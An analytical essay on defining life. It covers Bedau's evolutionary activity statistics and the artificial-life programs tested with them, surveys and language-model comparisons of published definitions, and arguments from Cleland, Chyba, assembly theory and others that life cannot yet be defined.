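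Bedau's answers are coherent, but they are weaker evidence for his theory than he suggests. Three of them follow almost directly from his decisions to make life a process and to give it two senses, so they give no independent reason to accept those decisions. Rival theories can also answer some of the same puzzles. For example, Boden's view that life requires metabolism in the strongest sense gives a clear answer to the puzzle about matter and form, because it implies that software creatures are not alive. Bedau accepts that a theory with equally good answers would be a serious competitor, but he does not go through the puzzles comparing his theory with a rival.

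### Measuring adaptation

In the 1990s several researchers, including Tom Ray with Tierra, reported that their programs showed open-ended evolution. Bedau objected that these reports were anecdotes based on unstated criteria. He and Packard wanted a test that anyone could apply to any evolving system.

Their idea is that useful innovations last. If a trait or a type of organism persists while selection keeps testing it, it is probably doing something useful. So the researcher chooses a kind of component, such as a genotype (a particular set of genes) or a family of species, and attaches a counter to each one. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used the simplest counter, which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. A component's activity *aᵢ*(*t*) is then its age at time *t*, or zero if it has gone extinct.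 Four statistics follow from the counters:

- *Diversity*, *D*(*t*), is the number of components that exist at time *t*.
- *Cumulative activity* is the sum of their activities: *A*cum(*t*) = Σ *aᵢ*(*t*).
- *Mean cumulative activity* is the average per component: *Ā*cum(*t*) = *A*cum(*t*) / *D*(*t*).
- *New activity* counts only components whose activity lies between a lower limit *a*₀ and an upper limit *a*₁: *A*new(*t*) = (1 / *D*(*t*)) × Σ *aᵢ*(*t*), for those *i* with *a*₀ ≤ *aᵢ*(*t*) ≤ *a*₁.

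The lower limit excludes components that may have survived by luck, and the upper limit excludes those that proved themselves long ago. In this invented example, four genotypes appear over six time steps:

| Genotype | Steps in which it exists | Activity at step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Q | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| R | 3 to 6 | 4 |
| S | 6 | 1 |

At step 6 the diversity is 3, because Q is extinct. Cumulative activity is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, and the mean is 11 / 3, or about 3.7. If the limits are 3 and 5, only R counts as a new adaptation, so new activity is 4 / 3, or about 1.3. P has lasted too long to count as new, and S has not yet lasted long enough to show that it is adaptive.

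Some useless genotypes also survive for a long time, so researchers need a control. Bedau, Snyder and Packard ran a "neutral shadow" alongside each simulation. The shadow has the same mutation rate as the simulation, and its births and deaths happen at the same times, but the computer picks at random which creature reproduces or dies, so a genotype's survival there can't be due to adaptation.

The researchers used the shadow to help set the limits for new activity. Low activities are relatively more common in the shadow and high ones in the real run, so above a crossover point, a genotype's survival is better evidence of adaptation than of luck. They placed *a*₀ and *a*₁ just either side of that point. They also subtracted the shadow's activity from that of the real run. If the shadow in the example had a mean activity of 2, only about 1.7 of the 3.7 would count as the effect of selection.

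Bedau had used counters earlier, in 1996, on a model by the economist Brian Arthur in which simulated people decide each night whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. Each person has several rules for predicting attendance and follows whichever has worked best recently. Bedau counted how often people used each rule. When people chose rules at random, use of every rule grew at a similar steady rate, but when they chose by success, the favourites kept changing. Bedau took these shifts as a picture of supple adaptation. The counters did detect adaptation, but the set of rules was fixed, so the model could not produce the new kinds of response that he later required for adaptation to be supple.

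### The fossil record and the first programs

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) compared two programs, Evita and Bugs, with the fossil record. Evita contained self-copying programs that competed only on speed. In Bugs, simulated creatures moved about a grid looking for food. The data for the biosphere came from two databases recording when families of species first and last appear as fossils, one covering 7,111 families of all kinds and the other 3,358 families of marine animals.

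Diversity and cumulative activity in the fossil record grew faster than linearly, despite mass extinctions. In both programs, adaptation was rapid at first and then stopped. New genotypes kept appearing, but they performed the same function equally well and replaced one another by chance.

The 1998 paper sorted evolving systems into three classes by their long-term trends. It also tested John Holland's Echo, a richer program whose creatures gather resources, fight, trade and mate.

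| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates, or with few interactions and low running costs |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates, frequent interactions and higher running costs |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

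Echo never reached class 3 at any setting Bedau, Snyder and Packard tried. They suspected that no existing program would, and said that building one that did was among the field's highest priorities.

A statistic is "unbounded" here if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as time goes to infinity. It therefore has to grow at least in proportion to time, so diversity that increased forever with the square root of time would still count as bounded. A more serious problem is that nobody can observe infinite time, so every classification extrapolates from a limited record.

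The evidence for putting the biosphere in class 3 is also less secure than the evidence about Echo. The fossil record has no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted, because a badly adapted one would probably have died out first. This means the biosphere, the only system to pass the test, was tested without an experimental control. Recent rocks have also yielded more fossils than old ones, which could make diversity seem to rise more than it did. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this bias and left it for later work.

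Another possibility is that the biosphere has not reached its limit yet. Bedau and colleagues noticed that the fossil curve resembles the early part of a Bugs run, before the creatures had used up the opportunities in their world. They thought that a bigger world would only postpone the halt, because the programs lack a feature of evolution on Earth, where new organisms create niches for other organisms and so the number of possible innovations keeps growing. This explanation is plausible, but the statistics show only that diversity grew, not why.

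### Programs that passed

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley took up the challenge with a series of deliberately simple models. The third had a grid of hosts, each with a fixed string of 32 bits. Parasites with their own 32-bit strings spread across the grid, and one parasite could displace another if its string matched the host's at least as well as the other's did. Diversity and mean activity both rose steadily, and new activity stayed positive. Maley concluded that this was the first artificial system known to show unbounded activity.

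The claim was heavily qualified, because new activity was still below that of the neutral shadow when the run ended. New activity was rising while the shadow's was falling, and Maley expected the two to cross in a longer run. But Maley's main conclusion was that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure, because a model this simple should not have the same evolutionary dynamics as life on Earth.

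Maley's model also seems to fail Bedau's own definition, so he could not easily reply that our intuitions about the model may be mistaken. The model's parasites always solve the same kind of problem, matching a string of bits, in the same kind of way. Their diversity grows because they keep spreading to unoccupied hosts. The test counts components but does not measure whether a new one does anything new.

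In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon makes a stronger claim, describing a program called Geb as the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid of creatures, each controlled by a small artificial neural network that grows according to the creature's genes. A creature can turn, move forward, and mate with or kill the creature in front of it. Its network takes input from the networks of nearby creatures. The first creatures have a single gene, and mating can lengthen the genotype by one gene at a time.

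Channon designed Geb so that selection would come only from what the creatures do to each other, with no food to find and no score to maximise. A creature's success depends on its neighbours' behaviour, which is also evolving, so the problem it faces keeps changing in the way that Bedau thought supple adaptation requires.

After Geb passed the test, Channon looked for faults in it. He mainly criticized how it used the neutral shadow to correct the activity figures. He devised a different correction, applied to individual components, and reports that Geb passed the revised test too. He also cites experiments by Stout and Spector, who tried to make obviously unlifelike systems pass the revised test and failed. Their result answers part of Maley's worry, since it suggests that such systems can't easily pass, but a few failed attempts cannot show that no trivial system would.

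Geb's success also depends on reading "unbounded" loosely. Only one creature fits in each square, so Geb can never contain more than 400 genotypes at once. Counting genes instead would raise that limit, but there would still be a limit if only genes in use count, because each network can have at most 20 nodes. Diversity in Geb can therefore grow only for a limited time. Maley makes the same point about the Earth, which has a finite number of molecules, and suggests asking only whether a system's diversity keeps growing until it approaches its physical limits. This is a fairer question, but adopting it means giving up the idea that the biosphere and the programs would behave differently if they ran forever.

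A system's class can also depend on its settings and on what the researcher counts. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish applied the statistics to Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecology. He used four classes, with the biosphere in the fourth, and found that changing only the mutation rate moved Ecolab among the other three. Bedau and colleagues had already accepted that a system might be in one class when they counted genes and another when they counted whole organisms. They also admitted that someone has to choose the components in advance, so the counters would not directly register an entirely new kind of component, such as the first many-celled body, which is a serious gap in a measure of novelty.

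None of these papers claims that only class 3 systems are alive. In 1996 Bedau proposed measuring how alive a system is by its "vitality", the rate at which new adaptations appear and persist. Echo, a class 2 system, keeps producing new adaptations, so by this measure it would be alive to some degree. In 1998 he wrote that no program had clearly shown the continually growing adaptation of the biosphere, which suggests a higher standard. The theory does not settle whether supple adaptation must grow or only continue, and whether most artificial life programs count as alive depends on the answer.

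### Hard cases

One objection to Bedau's theory is that some ecosystems settle into a stable state in which nothing seems to evolve, yet their plants and animals are obviously alive. Bedau replies that these ecosystems arose through supple adaptation and that their stability is temporary. He treats this as a factual claim and says his theory is false if some ecosystems permanently stop adapting. Boden gives the example of a species that never evolves at all, which Bedau dismisses as a fantasy with no bearing on any life we could find or make.

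Bedau helpfully says what would refute him, but his reply has an odd consequence. Suppose an ecosystem has been stable for a million years and an asteroid then destroys it. On his account, whether it was undergoing supple adaptation during that time depends on whether it would have changed later if the asteroid had missed. He would do better to rely on the second part of his definition. The organisms exist because of past adaptation, which could be enough to make them alive even if adaptation never resumed. The drawback is that secondary life could then outlast the primary life it came from.

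Mules and neutered cats contribute nothing to the future evolution of their species. They still count as alive under this definition because they exist only through fertile animals that belong to an evolving biosphere. Like the NASA definition, it has difficulty excluding a dead mule. In 1996 Bedau suggested adding a separate condition, such as having a metabolism, and Ma later proposed a similar remedy.

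An artificial bacterium that chemists assembled from simple ingredients would be a harder case for the theory than the mule, because it would have no ancestors. An evolving biosphere produced the chemists, but it also produced the people who make cars. Bedau would have to say why the biosphere explains the bacterium in the right way to make it alive, but not the car. The obvious difference is that the bacterium maintains itself, but citing that difference would again rely on metabolism.

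Firms and traders in a market continually find new responses to changes that nobody predicted, many of them caused by other firms and traders. Bedau and Packard had earlier avoided calling such systems alive by making supple adaptation only a necessary condition of life. Bedau later accepted that economies, scientific communities, or populations of clay crystals deserve to count as living if they undergo supple adaptation. He adds that people already speak of an economy's vitality, though he concedes that this may be only a metaphor.

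This reply is consistent with his method, since he never promised to match our intuitions. But markets also count against the theory by his own standard, which is that supple adaptation should explain why the hallmarks of life occur together. Markets have no genetic programs and no special set of large molecules, so if they undergo supple adaptation, then supple adaptation alone does not produce these hallmarks. Bedau's explanation of the special molecules assumes a process with birth, reproduction and death, such as natural selection. He leaves open whether the final theory should count only systems that adapt by natural selection. That restriction would exclude many markets and explain more of Mayr's list, but it would bring the theory much closer to the NASA definition.

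When the body meets a new infection, the immune system's antibody-making white blood cells multiply and mutate, and those whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply further. In *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life*, Bedau (1992) mentions the immune system as a natural system that evolves quickly and asks, without answering, whether it could count as alive. In his later theory, he lists it among the organ systems, which would give it secondary life.

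But if the immune system undergoes supple adaptation, it has primary life too. A person would then be alive only in the secondary sense, while their immune system would be alive in the primary sense. Bedau could avoid this by saying that making another antibody is a familiar kind of response to a familiar kind of problem, as with the thermostat. Someone else could call each antibody a new solution to a new disease. The theory needs a standard for when a response is new in kind, and counting components does not provide one.

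## How far the definitions of life disagree

The definitions covered so far classify viruses, mules and computer programs differently, but a few examples cannot show how widespread the disagreement is. Researchers have tried to measure it by collecting definitions, counting their words, searching thousands of biology articles, and having language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) compare definitions in pairs. The methods measure different things, and their results do not match.

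### Counting definitions and counting words

The biologist Radu Popa collected definitions for his book *Between Necessity and Probability* (2004). According to Txchnologist (2012), he gave up counting after about 300. *Reflections on Keywords* puts the number at over 100 and says the definitions often conflict.

These totals are a poor measure of disagreement. Ten authors can word one idea in ten ways, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The totals can also understate disagreement. Joyce and Benner accept the same NASA definition, so a catalogue lists it once, but their readings of "self-sustaining" lead to opposite conclusions about viruses.

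In *Vocabulary of Definitions of Life Suggests a Definition* (2011), the molecular biologist Edward Trifonov looked for what the definitions have in common. He analysed the words in 123 published definitions and sorted the defining terms into nine groups of related meaning. He judged that two of these groups, reproduction and variation, were the smallest set that would make a concise and inclusive definition, and so defined life as "self-reproduction with variations".

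This is close to Maynard Smith's definition. It excludes the mule, which nearly all the authors in Trifonov's sample would presumably have called alive.

A summary that counts the most common terms in several definitions can misclassify a case that its contributors classify correctly, because it ignores how each definition combines those terms. Suppose one author requires metabolism and reproduction, another requires reproduction and a boundary, and a third requires metabolism and a boundary. Two of the three mention each property, so a definition built from the most common terms would require all three properties. None of the authors holds that definition, and each would count as alive some things that it excludes.

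Critics have also objected that Trifonov's conclusion depended partly on the count and partly on his own decisions about which words belonged together and which groups to keep. He also didn't make clear what he meant by "self-reproduction". If it means exact copying, it is hard to see how it could happen "with variations". Other critics deny that reproduction belongs in a definition of life, since someone might build an organism that is as complicated as an animal but cannot reproduce.

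Even a perfect count would show only which terms are popular. Scientists often repeat a definition they learned from a textbook or a colleague, and each repetition raises the count but is not further evidence that the definition is right.

Trifonov thought the authors could probably have reached a consensus if they could have met, although some lived two centuries apart. A later project brought some living authors together by email, but the result was less encouraging.

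### Lifeness in 30,000 articles

In *Beyond categorical definitions of life*, Malaterre and Chartier examined how biologists describe particular things in more than 30,000 scientific articles, rather than using definitions as their data. They used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. For example, an article that mentions enzymes is more likely than most to mention catalysis.

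They applied this to bacteria, archaea, viruses, phages (viruses that infect bacteria), plasmids (small loops of DNA that can pass between cells), prions, and adenine, a component of DNA. They found eight groups of properties. Two concerned metabolism and catalysis, three concerned interactions with the environment, and the others concerned genetics, the ability to evolve, and structure. They had not expected interactions with the environment to be so prominent.

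Each thing then has a profile showing how strongly the articles associate it with each group of properties. Malaterre and Chartier propose using these profiles to assess a thing's "lifeness", instead of a definition that sorts everything into living or non-living. By this measure, viruses are less alive than bacteria.

A profile keeps information that a single verdict loses. It can record, for example, that a virus scores higher than a mule on evolution and lower on metabolism. But deciding which is more alive still requires choosing how much weight to give each property, the same problem that a list of criteria raises. Profiles give a clear ranking only when one thing scores at least as high as another on every property.

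The profiles also reflect what biologists find worth writing about. Biologists rarely need to point out in an article that a bacterium has a boundary, but researchers who study brain disease have good reason to write about how prions spread. A property could therefore be prominent in the articles because it is medically important or puzzling, rather than because it matters to being alive.

The profiles also do not show that life itself is a matter of degree. Water can be more or less hot, but it still boils at a definite temperature. *Is Life Binary or Gradual?* acknowledges that science has not settled whether life has such a threshold, but argues that any threshold must lie at a finer level than the everyday division between living and non-living things.

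### Sixty-eight definitions compared by language models

*What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Biological Theory*, is the most detailed attempt to map the disagreement. The team asked scholars whose published work bore on the nature of life to define it in about three sentences. The scholars could consider any possible life, not only life on Earth, and some argued against defining it at all. The final sample had 68 definitions. Forty-one of the contributors worked in the United States and nine in the United Kingdom. Two contributors, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the Tufts University biologist Michael Levin, were also members of the team.

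The team first sorted the definitions by hand, allowing each to appear under several headings. The most common heading was dynamics, including self-organisation, at 29 percent. Thermodynamics and energy came next at 26 percent, then information or pattern at 25 percent. They listed only 14 definitions, or 21 percent, under reproduction, evolution and heredity. At least eight definitions missing from that heading also mention reproduction or replication, so the low figure contradicts Trifonov less than it seems to. In one of them, the cosmologist George Ellis defines life as any open system that "reproduces and has agency". Sorting by hand, like counting words, depends on someone's judgement about which words are important.

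They then used three language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to score the similarity of every pair of definitions. A score of 1 meant that the two agreed in both their main framework and their details, 0 that they were independent, and −1 that they were fundamentally opposed. Each model scored each pair six times, three in each order, so the final score *r* was an average of 18 numbers.

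To group the definitions, the team converted each score into a distance, *d* = √(2(1 − *r*)), which is 0 for identical definitions, about 1.4 for independent ones, and 2 for opposed ones. A clustering program started with every definition in its own group and repeatedly merged the two closest groups, measuring the distance between groups by their two least similar members. The team stopped when another merger would have combined clearly different ideas. This left eight clusters, which Claude named and summarized.

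| Cluster | Definitions | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Autonomy | 24 | Life maintains itself, pursues goals and processes information |
| Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems | 21 | Life organises itself far from equilibrium by using energy |
| Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems | 8 | Life is a physical and chemical system that maintains and reproduces itself |
| Self-Sustaining Dynamic Patterns | 4 | Life is a pattern that keeps recreating the conditions for its own existence |
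| Pragmatic Definitional Skepticism | 4 | Definitions of life are tools for particular purposes |
| Informational Self-Replication | 3 | Life is information that copies itself |
| Perceptual Categorization | 2 | The line between living and non-living depends on the observer |
| Dynamic Relational Process | 2 | Life is movement and exchange, and depends on other living things |

The two largest clusters contain 66 percent of the definitions and lie next to each other. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign of an emerging consensus that combines physical principles, information and agency. But they collected the definitions only once, so they cannot tell whether agreement is growing.

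They also drew a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, a technique that places similar definitions near each other. They interpret the horizontal direction as running from definitions that depend on an observer to objective ones, and the vertical direction as running from processes to things. These are reasonable descriptions of the map, but t-SNE gives no special meaning to its directions, and rotating the map would not make it less accurate. The map is therefore weak evidence that these two contrasts are the main ones dividing the contributors.

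### How much the clusters depend on the model

The eight clusters come from averaging the three models' scores. Bender and colleagues also published the clusters from each model separately, and these differ considerably.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Largest cluster | Cognitive Agency (25) | Far-From-Equilibrium Systems (16) | Self-Organizing Systems (32) |
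| Nick Lane's definition | Definitional Pragmatism | Far-From-Equilibrium Systems | Non-Ergodic Evolution |
| Michael Levin's definition | Self-Organizing Thermodynamic Computation | Goal-Directed Cognition | Self-Organizing Systems |
| Larissa Albantakis's definition | Self-Replicating Information Systems | Multidimensional Continuum | Evolutionary Complexity |

The preprint gives 11 clusters for Llama, but the ten that Bender and colleagues list already contain all 68 definitions.

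All three models put Chris Fields and Donald Hoffman, who both doubt that the living and the non-living are objectively different, in a cluster of their own. Three contributors who question the value of a general definition also stay together in every model's clusters. GPT-4o groups Albantakis, who thinks that calling something alive is "just a label", with these three, but Claude puts her among people who define life by replication, which looks like a mistake.

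Bender and colleagues report that any two of the models agreed on whether to group two definitions together for 71 to 76 percent of pairs. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most pairs are apart in any grouping like this. According to the membership lists, Claude's clusters put 22 percent of all pairs together and GPT-4o's put 14 percent together. If both models had filled clusters of those sizes at random, they would have agreed on (0.22 × 0.14) + (0.78 × 0.86), or about 70 percent of pairs. They agreed on 75 percent. Of the 506 pairs together in Claude's clusters, only 127, about a quarter, are also together in GPT-4o's.

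The models' similarity scores agreed much better, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.81. The models largely matched on which definitions resemble each other but differed on where to divide them into clusters. This supports Bender and colleagues' conclusion that the definitions form a continuum, but it is hard to reconcile with their further claim that the eight clusters are stable types of expert opinion.

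Andy Adamatzky, a computer scientist, gave a definition nearly identical to Trifonov's: "Reproduction. with mutations." It shares a cluster with three other definitions in Claude's results and two in Llama's, and it is alone in GPT-4o's. So the definition Trifonov presented as common ground looks like a minority view here. One reason is that the samples differ. Another is that Trifonov could count a mention of reproduction in a long definition towards his total, whereas the models compared whole definitions, and few contributors thought reproduction and variation were enough to define life.

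### What the scores can show about agreement

As Bender and colleagues acknowledge, the contributors were not a random sample, so the percentages are not estimates of what scientists believe. The large cluster on cognition and goals may reflect whom they invited, since Levin's own definition describes living things as cognitive systems. A different team might have invited more virologists and fewer people who study minds.

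Using three models reduces the effect of any one model's peculiarities, but the models were probably trained on much of the same text and could share errors. People sorted the definitions by topic, but only models scored the pairs, so there are no human scores to compare with theirs. All three models gave more positive scores than negative ones. This may be because the definitions are similar, or because the models detected shared vocabulary more readily than contradictions.

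The models also made errors when they summarized the clusters. Claude's largest cluster has 25 definitions, but Claude reported how many of "23" contained each theme. Adamatzky's definition was the only one in its cluster, and Bender and colleagues' supplementary file shows that GPT-4o's summary added that reproduction transfers genetic material, which Adamatzky had not mentioned. This matters because his definition could apply to a self-copying program, but GPT-4o's version suggests that it could not.

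A more basic problem is that similar definitions can disagree about what is alive. The biologist Will Ratcliff defined life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of open-ended Darwinian evolution". Agüera y Arcas allowed life in any environment that supports computation, including a computer. The programs in Tierra are alive by the second definition but not the first, yet Claude's results put both definitions in the same cluster. Conversely, a definition based on metabolism and one based on heredity could have little in common and still agree about all but a few awkward cases among the organisms on Earth. The scores measure how similarly people describe life, which is only indirect evidence of whether they agree about which things are alive.

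The project roughly tested Trifonov's hope that authors could agree if they met. More than 30 researchers, nearly all contributors, discussed the question in a long email exchange, which Kofman, Adami and colleagues (2026) published as *Defining Life: A Conversation* in a special issue of the journal *Organisms*. They describe many disagreements and say that experts still differ even about whether a definition is possible or useful. However, nobody had asked the participants to negotiate a common definition, so this is only weak evidence that they could not have produced one. Even persistent disagreement does not by itself show that life cannot be defined.

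### Different answers and different questions

People can also define life differently because they are answering different questions. In *Characterizing life* (2021), the philosopher Emily Parke distinguishes several ways in which accounts of life vary. An account can be about individuals or collectives, such as populations. It can be material, requiring life to be made of a certain kind of stuff, or functional, requiring only that it do certain things. It can also draw a sharp boundary or treat life as a matter of degree.

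The table classifies some of the definitions already discussed. The classifications are the author's own, and some are debatable.

| Definition | Individual or collective | Material or functional | Sharp or graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Belin's list | Mainly individual | Functional | Graded |
| NASA definition | Collective | Material, because it requires chemistry | Sharp as written |
| Autopoiesis | Individual | Functional, but only in physical space | Sharp |
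| Supple adaptation | Collective, then individual | Functional | Graded for collectives, mostly sharp for individuals |
| Lyfe | Collective | Functional | Sharp, with "sublyfe" for partial cases |

Someone could accept both Joyce's account of populations and Maturana and Varela's account of individuals without contradiction, by saying that a mule is a living individual and its parents belong to evolving populations. Some of Bender and colleagues' contributors make this distinction. Jamie Davies wrote that populations of living things can reproduce although not every individual can. Szathmáry went further, saying that a living world could exist without living systems, meaning that things could evolve without being individually alive.

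Definitions of life can also differ about materials without conflicting. Joyce requires chemistry for the practical purposes of NASA's search, while Langton is interested in every possible form of life. But Boden and Bedau disagree about whether software could be alive even though they both want an account of life in general.

On the last dimension, Bender and colleagues classified 54 percent of their definitions as treating life as continuous. A biologist who calls a virus partly alive and a colleague who calls it lifeless may agree about everything the virus does and disagree only about whether to draw a line on a continuum. Nick Lane, one of the contributors, considers any such line arbitrary. But if there is a real threshold in nature, as *Is Life Binary or Gradual?* allows, one of the two biologists could be wrong about a fact as well as about how to use the word "alive".

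Researchers can also disagree about which question to ask. Bedau treats populations as primary, so he would regard a theory based only on individuals as incomplete, even if it answered its own question correctly.

Researchers could separate these kinds of disagreement by asking the people who contributed definitions to classify the same cases. They could ask whether a particular mule is alive, whether mules form a living population, and whether either answer would change if the mule were made of silicon. Contributors who gave the same answers would agree about life to that extent, even if their definitions sounded different. If contributors still disagreed about whether a virus is alive after specifying whether they meant the particle, the infected cell or the evolving lineage, that would be better evidence of a real dispute than the distance between their definitions on a map.

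## Arguments that life cannot be defined or is not a natural kind

Persistent disagreement has led some philosophers and scientists to give up on defining life, though for different reasons. Some think nobody can define it yet, because biology lacks a theory of what all living things have in common. Others think nobody ever will, because the everyday concept is too loose or because living things do not form a natural kind. Still others think a definition would be useless even if someone found one. A better theory of biology could make a definition possible without making it useful. And if laboratories do well without a definition, their success is not evidence either way about whether life is a natural kind.

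### Water before molecular theory

The best-known argument that it is too early to define life comes from Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba. *Defining 'Life'* (2002) compares people who try to define life now with people who tried to define water before chemists knew about molecules.

They argue that a definition analyses a concept that people already have. This works for "bachelor", because being a bachelor is just meeting the conditions people attach to the word, but not for a natural kind, because something can have all the features people use to recognise the kind and still not belong to it. In the seventeenth century people debated whether bats were birds, since bats seemed more like birds than like rodents. The word "jade" once covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that chemists later found to be different.

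Before molecular theory, anyone defining water could only list its observable properties, such as being wet, odourless and able to quench thirst. Different people would list different properties and had no way to find out which were essential. Alchemists called nitric acid "strong water". Molecular theory allowed chemists to identify water as H₂O, which includes ice, steam and the unfamiliar solids that form under high pressure, but excludes nitric acid. The theory also helps explain why stream water differs from ocean water. Cleland and Chyba regard the identification as a discovery about water rather than an analysis of the word, since most of what people call water contains other substances.

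They think that people who argue about whether metabolism or evolution is essential to life are in the same position as those early students of water, and cannot settle the argument without a general theory of living systems. They do not promise that anyone will find one. If life is not a natural kind, they say, its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. Whether or not life is a natural kind, trading counterexamples will not reveal its nature.

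Benner holds that a definition already embodies a theory, which suggests the reply that the NASA definition has Darwinian theory behind it. A response to Benner on the website Primordial Scoop objects that "water is H₂O" presupposed molecular theory, whereas biology has no general theory of life. It also questions whether Benner's proposal can explain the hallmarks of life, such as a living system's ability to sustain itself for a long time. Darwinian theory is well confirmed for organisms on Earth, but we lack evidence that it covers all life.

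The comparison with water has two weaknesses. First, chemists were trying to find out what water consists of, but biologists already know in great detail what organisms consist of. Second, a theory of life would have to explain something else, perhaps a form of organisation, and the history of chemistry gives little idea of what that would be.

A good theory may also fail to produce a single definition. Chemists understand acids well, but they still use more than one definition of "acid". Under one definition, an acid is a substance that gives up hydrogen ions, and under another, it is a substance that accepts pairs of electrons. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it is an acid only under the second definition. Chemists use whichever definition suits the reaction they are studying, and biologists with a good theory of life might still use several definitions of "life".

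### The problem of one example

Cleland thinks a general theory of life will require more examples of life. Jabr, in *Why Life Does Not Really Exist*, reports her argument that studying only life on Earth is like developing a theory of mammals by observing only zebras. Someone who knew only zebras could not tell that milk production is common to all mammals but stripes are not.

Studying more organisms on Earth does not solve the problem, because they all share an ancestor. If all *n* independent cases so far have had some feature, a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that the next one will have it as (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). If a million species had each acquired DNA independently, we could be almost certain that the next form of life would use it. But they all inherited it, so *n* is 1 and the estimate is only 2/3. The rule assumes that we begin with no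 idea how common the feature is, so this isn't a serious estimate for alien life, but it does show that a million related species provide little more evidence than one.

Biologists can generalise with more confidence about features that have evolved independently many times, such as eyes and wings. But eyes and wings evolved in organisms that already had cells, genes and a metabolism, so they provide no independent evidence about the features that matter most to a definition of life.

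Cleland and Chyba give an example of what a second form of life might be like. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that early cells may have had protein-based metabolisms and reproduced before they could copy genetic information exactly. If so, they could have existed before Darwinian evolution began. This is not a leading theory of life's origin on Earth, but if astronauts found such cells elsewhere, the cells would not count as life under the NASA definition.

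### Tentative criteria

Cleland suggests that scientists should treat the usual features of life as tentative criteria rather than defining ones. They would then investigate something with only some of the features as an anomaly, rather than dismiss it for failing a definition.

The Viking results show what difference this could make. Cleland and Chyba quote the head of the Viking biology team, who wrote in 1978 that the labelled release data alone would almost certainly have passed as "presumptive evidence of biology". Scientists rejected that interpretation mainly because another instrument found no organic compounds. Although it was not designed to detect life, they in effect used it to apply a biochemical definition of life that requires detectable organic compounds. Later research suggested that the instrument could have missed as many as a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. If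 scientists had treated organic compounds as a tentative criterion, the conflicting results would have been a reason to investigate further.

However, tentative criteria are similar to a working definition, which scientists can also revise. They differ mainly in how they treat something that doesn't fit, which matters more when scientists are interpreting a result than when they are planning a mission. A spacecraft can carry only a few instruments, so its designers have to decide which features to look for whether they use tentative criteria or a working definition.

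### Assembly theory

Assembly theory is a recent candidate for the general theory that Cleland and Chyba wanted. The physicist Sara Walker and the chemist Leroy Cronin developed it with colleagues. Its central measure is the *assembly index*, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from its basic parts, when anything already built can be reused.

The word BANANA, for example, can be built from single letters in four steps, by joining N and A to make NA, two copies of NA to make NANA, B and A to make BA, and finally BA and NANA to make BANANA. No route is shorter, so its index is 4. PLANET also has six letters, but none of them repeats, so its index is 5. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds rather than letters.

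The number of copies of an object also matters in the theory. One complicated molecule might form by accident, but many identical ones suggest a process that makes them reliably. If ten different joins were equally likely at every step, the chance of following one particular 15-step route would be 1 in 10¹⁵. Real chemistry favours some joins over others, so this is not an estimate for any actual molecule, but it shows why chance becomes a poor explanation as the index rises.

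In 2021 Cronin, Walker and colleagues reported using mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments, to estimate the index for a range of samples. Only samples produced by living things had molecules with an index above about 15. If this threshold is reliable, a spacecraft could look for life without assuming that it uses DNA or any known metabolism.

In 2024 Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated that some clusters of atoms in mineral crystals have assembly indices above 15, although no organism made them. A defender could reply that the threshold applies to separate molecules, not to pieces of a crystal. In the same year Hector Zenil's group argued that the index adds little to existing measures of data compression, and reported that those measures separated the samples as well or better. Walker, Cronin and colleagues answer that the index is mathematically different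 from compression measures and that compression does not account for how objects form.

The philosopher John Dupré (2025) raises a more basic objection in *The Meaning of 'Life'*. He attributes to Walker the proposal that something is alive if its assembly index is above 15, and points out that a smartphone meets this condition. A phone found on a distant planet would be excellent evidence that something had lived there, but the phone itself would not be alive. Dupré says we would want to know whether we had found the planet's inhabitants or one of their rubbish dumps.

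A dead mule poses the same problem for assembly theory as it did for Darwinian definitions. Just after the mule dies, its body contains nearly the same molecules as before, with the same assembly indices. Assembly theory may therefore provide a good sign of past or present life without defining it. Unlike molecular theory, it also explains few other features of what it identifies. The structure of H₂O helps explain why water boils at 100°C, but an index above 15 does not explain why organisms repair themselves. The researchers also set the threshold using samples from Earth, so it too relies on a single example of life.

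### Planets before exoplanets

The philosopher Kelly Smith replied to Cleland and Chyba in *Life is hard* (2016), calling their position "definitional pessimism". He argued that they hold biologists to an ideal of necessary and sufficient conditions that is controversial even among philosophers. That ideal comes from logic and the physical sciences, and may not suit biology.

Smith also thought they had chosen the wrong comparison. He compared today's biologists with planetary scientists before anyone had found planets around other stars. Those scientists had studied only one planetary system, but knew a lot about it and had a reasonable idea of what to look for elsewhere.

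A later discovery partly supports Smith. In 1995 astronomers found a planet about half as massive as Jupiter that circled a Sun-like star in just over four days. The usual theories of planet formation had not led them to expect such a large planet so close to its star, but they still recognised it as a planet. Studying only the Solar System had given them a good enough concept to recognise a new case, though not a good general theory.

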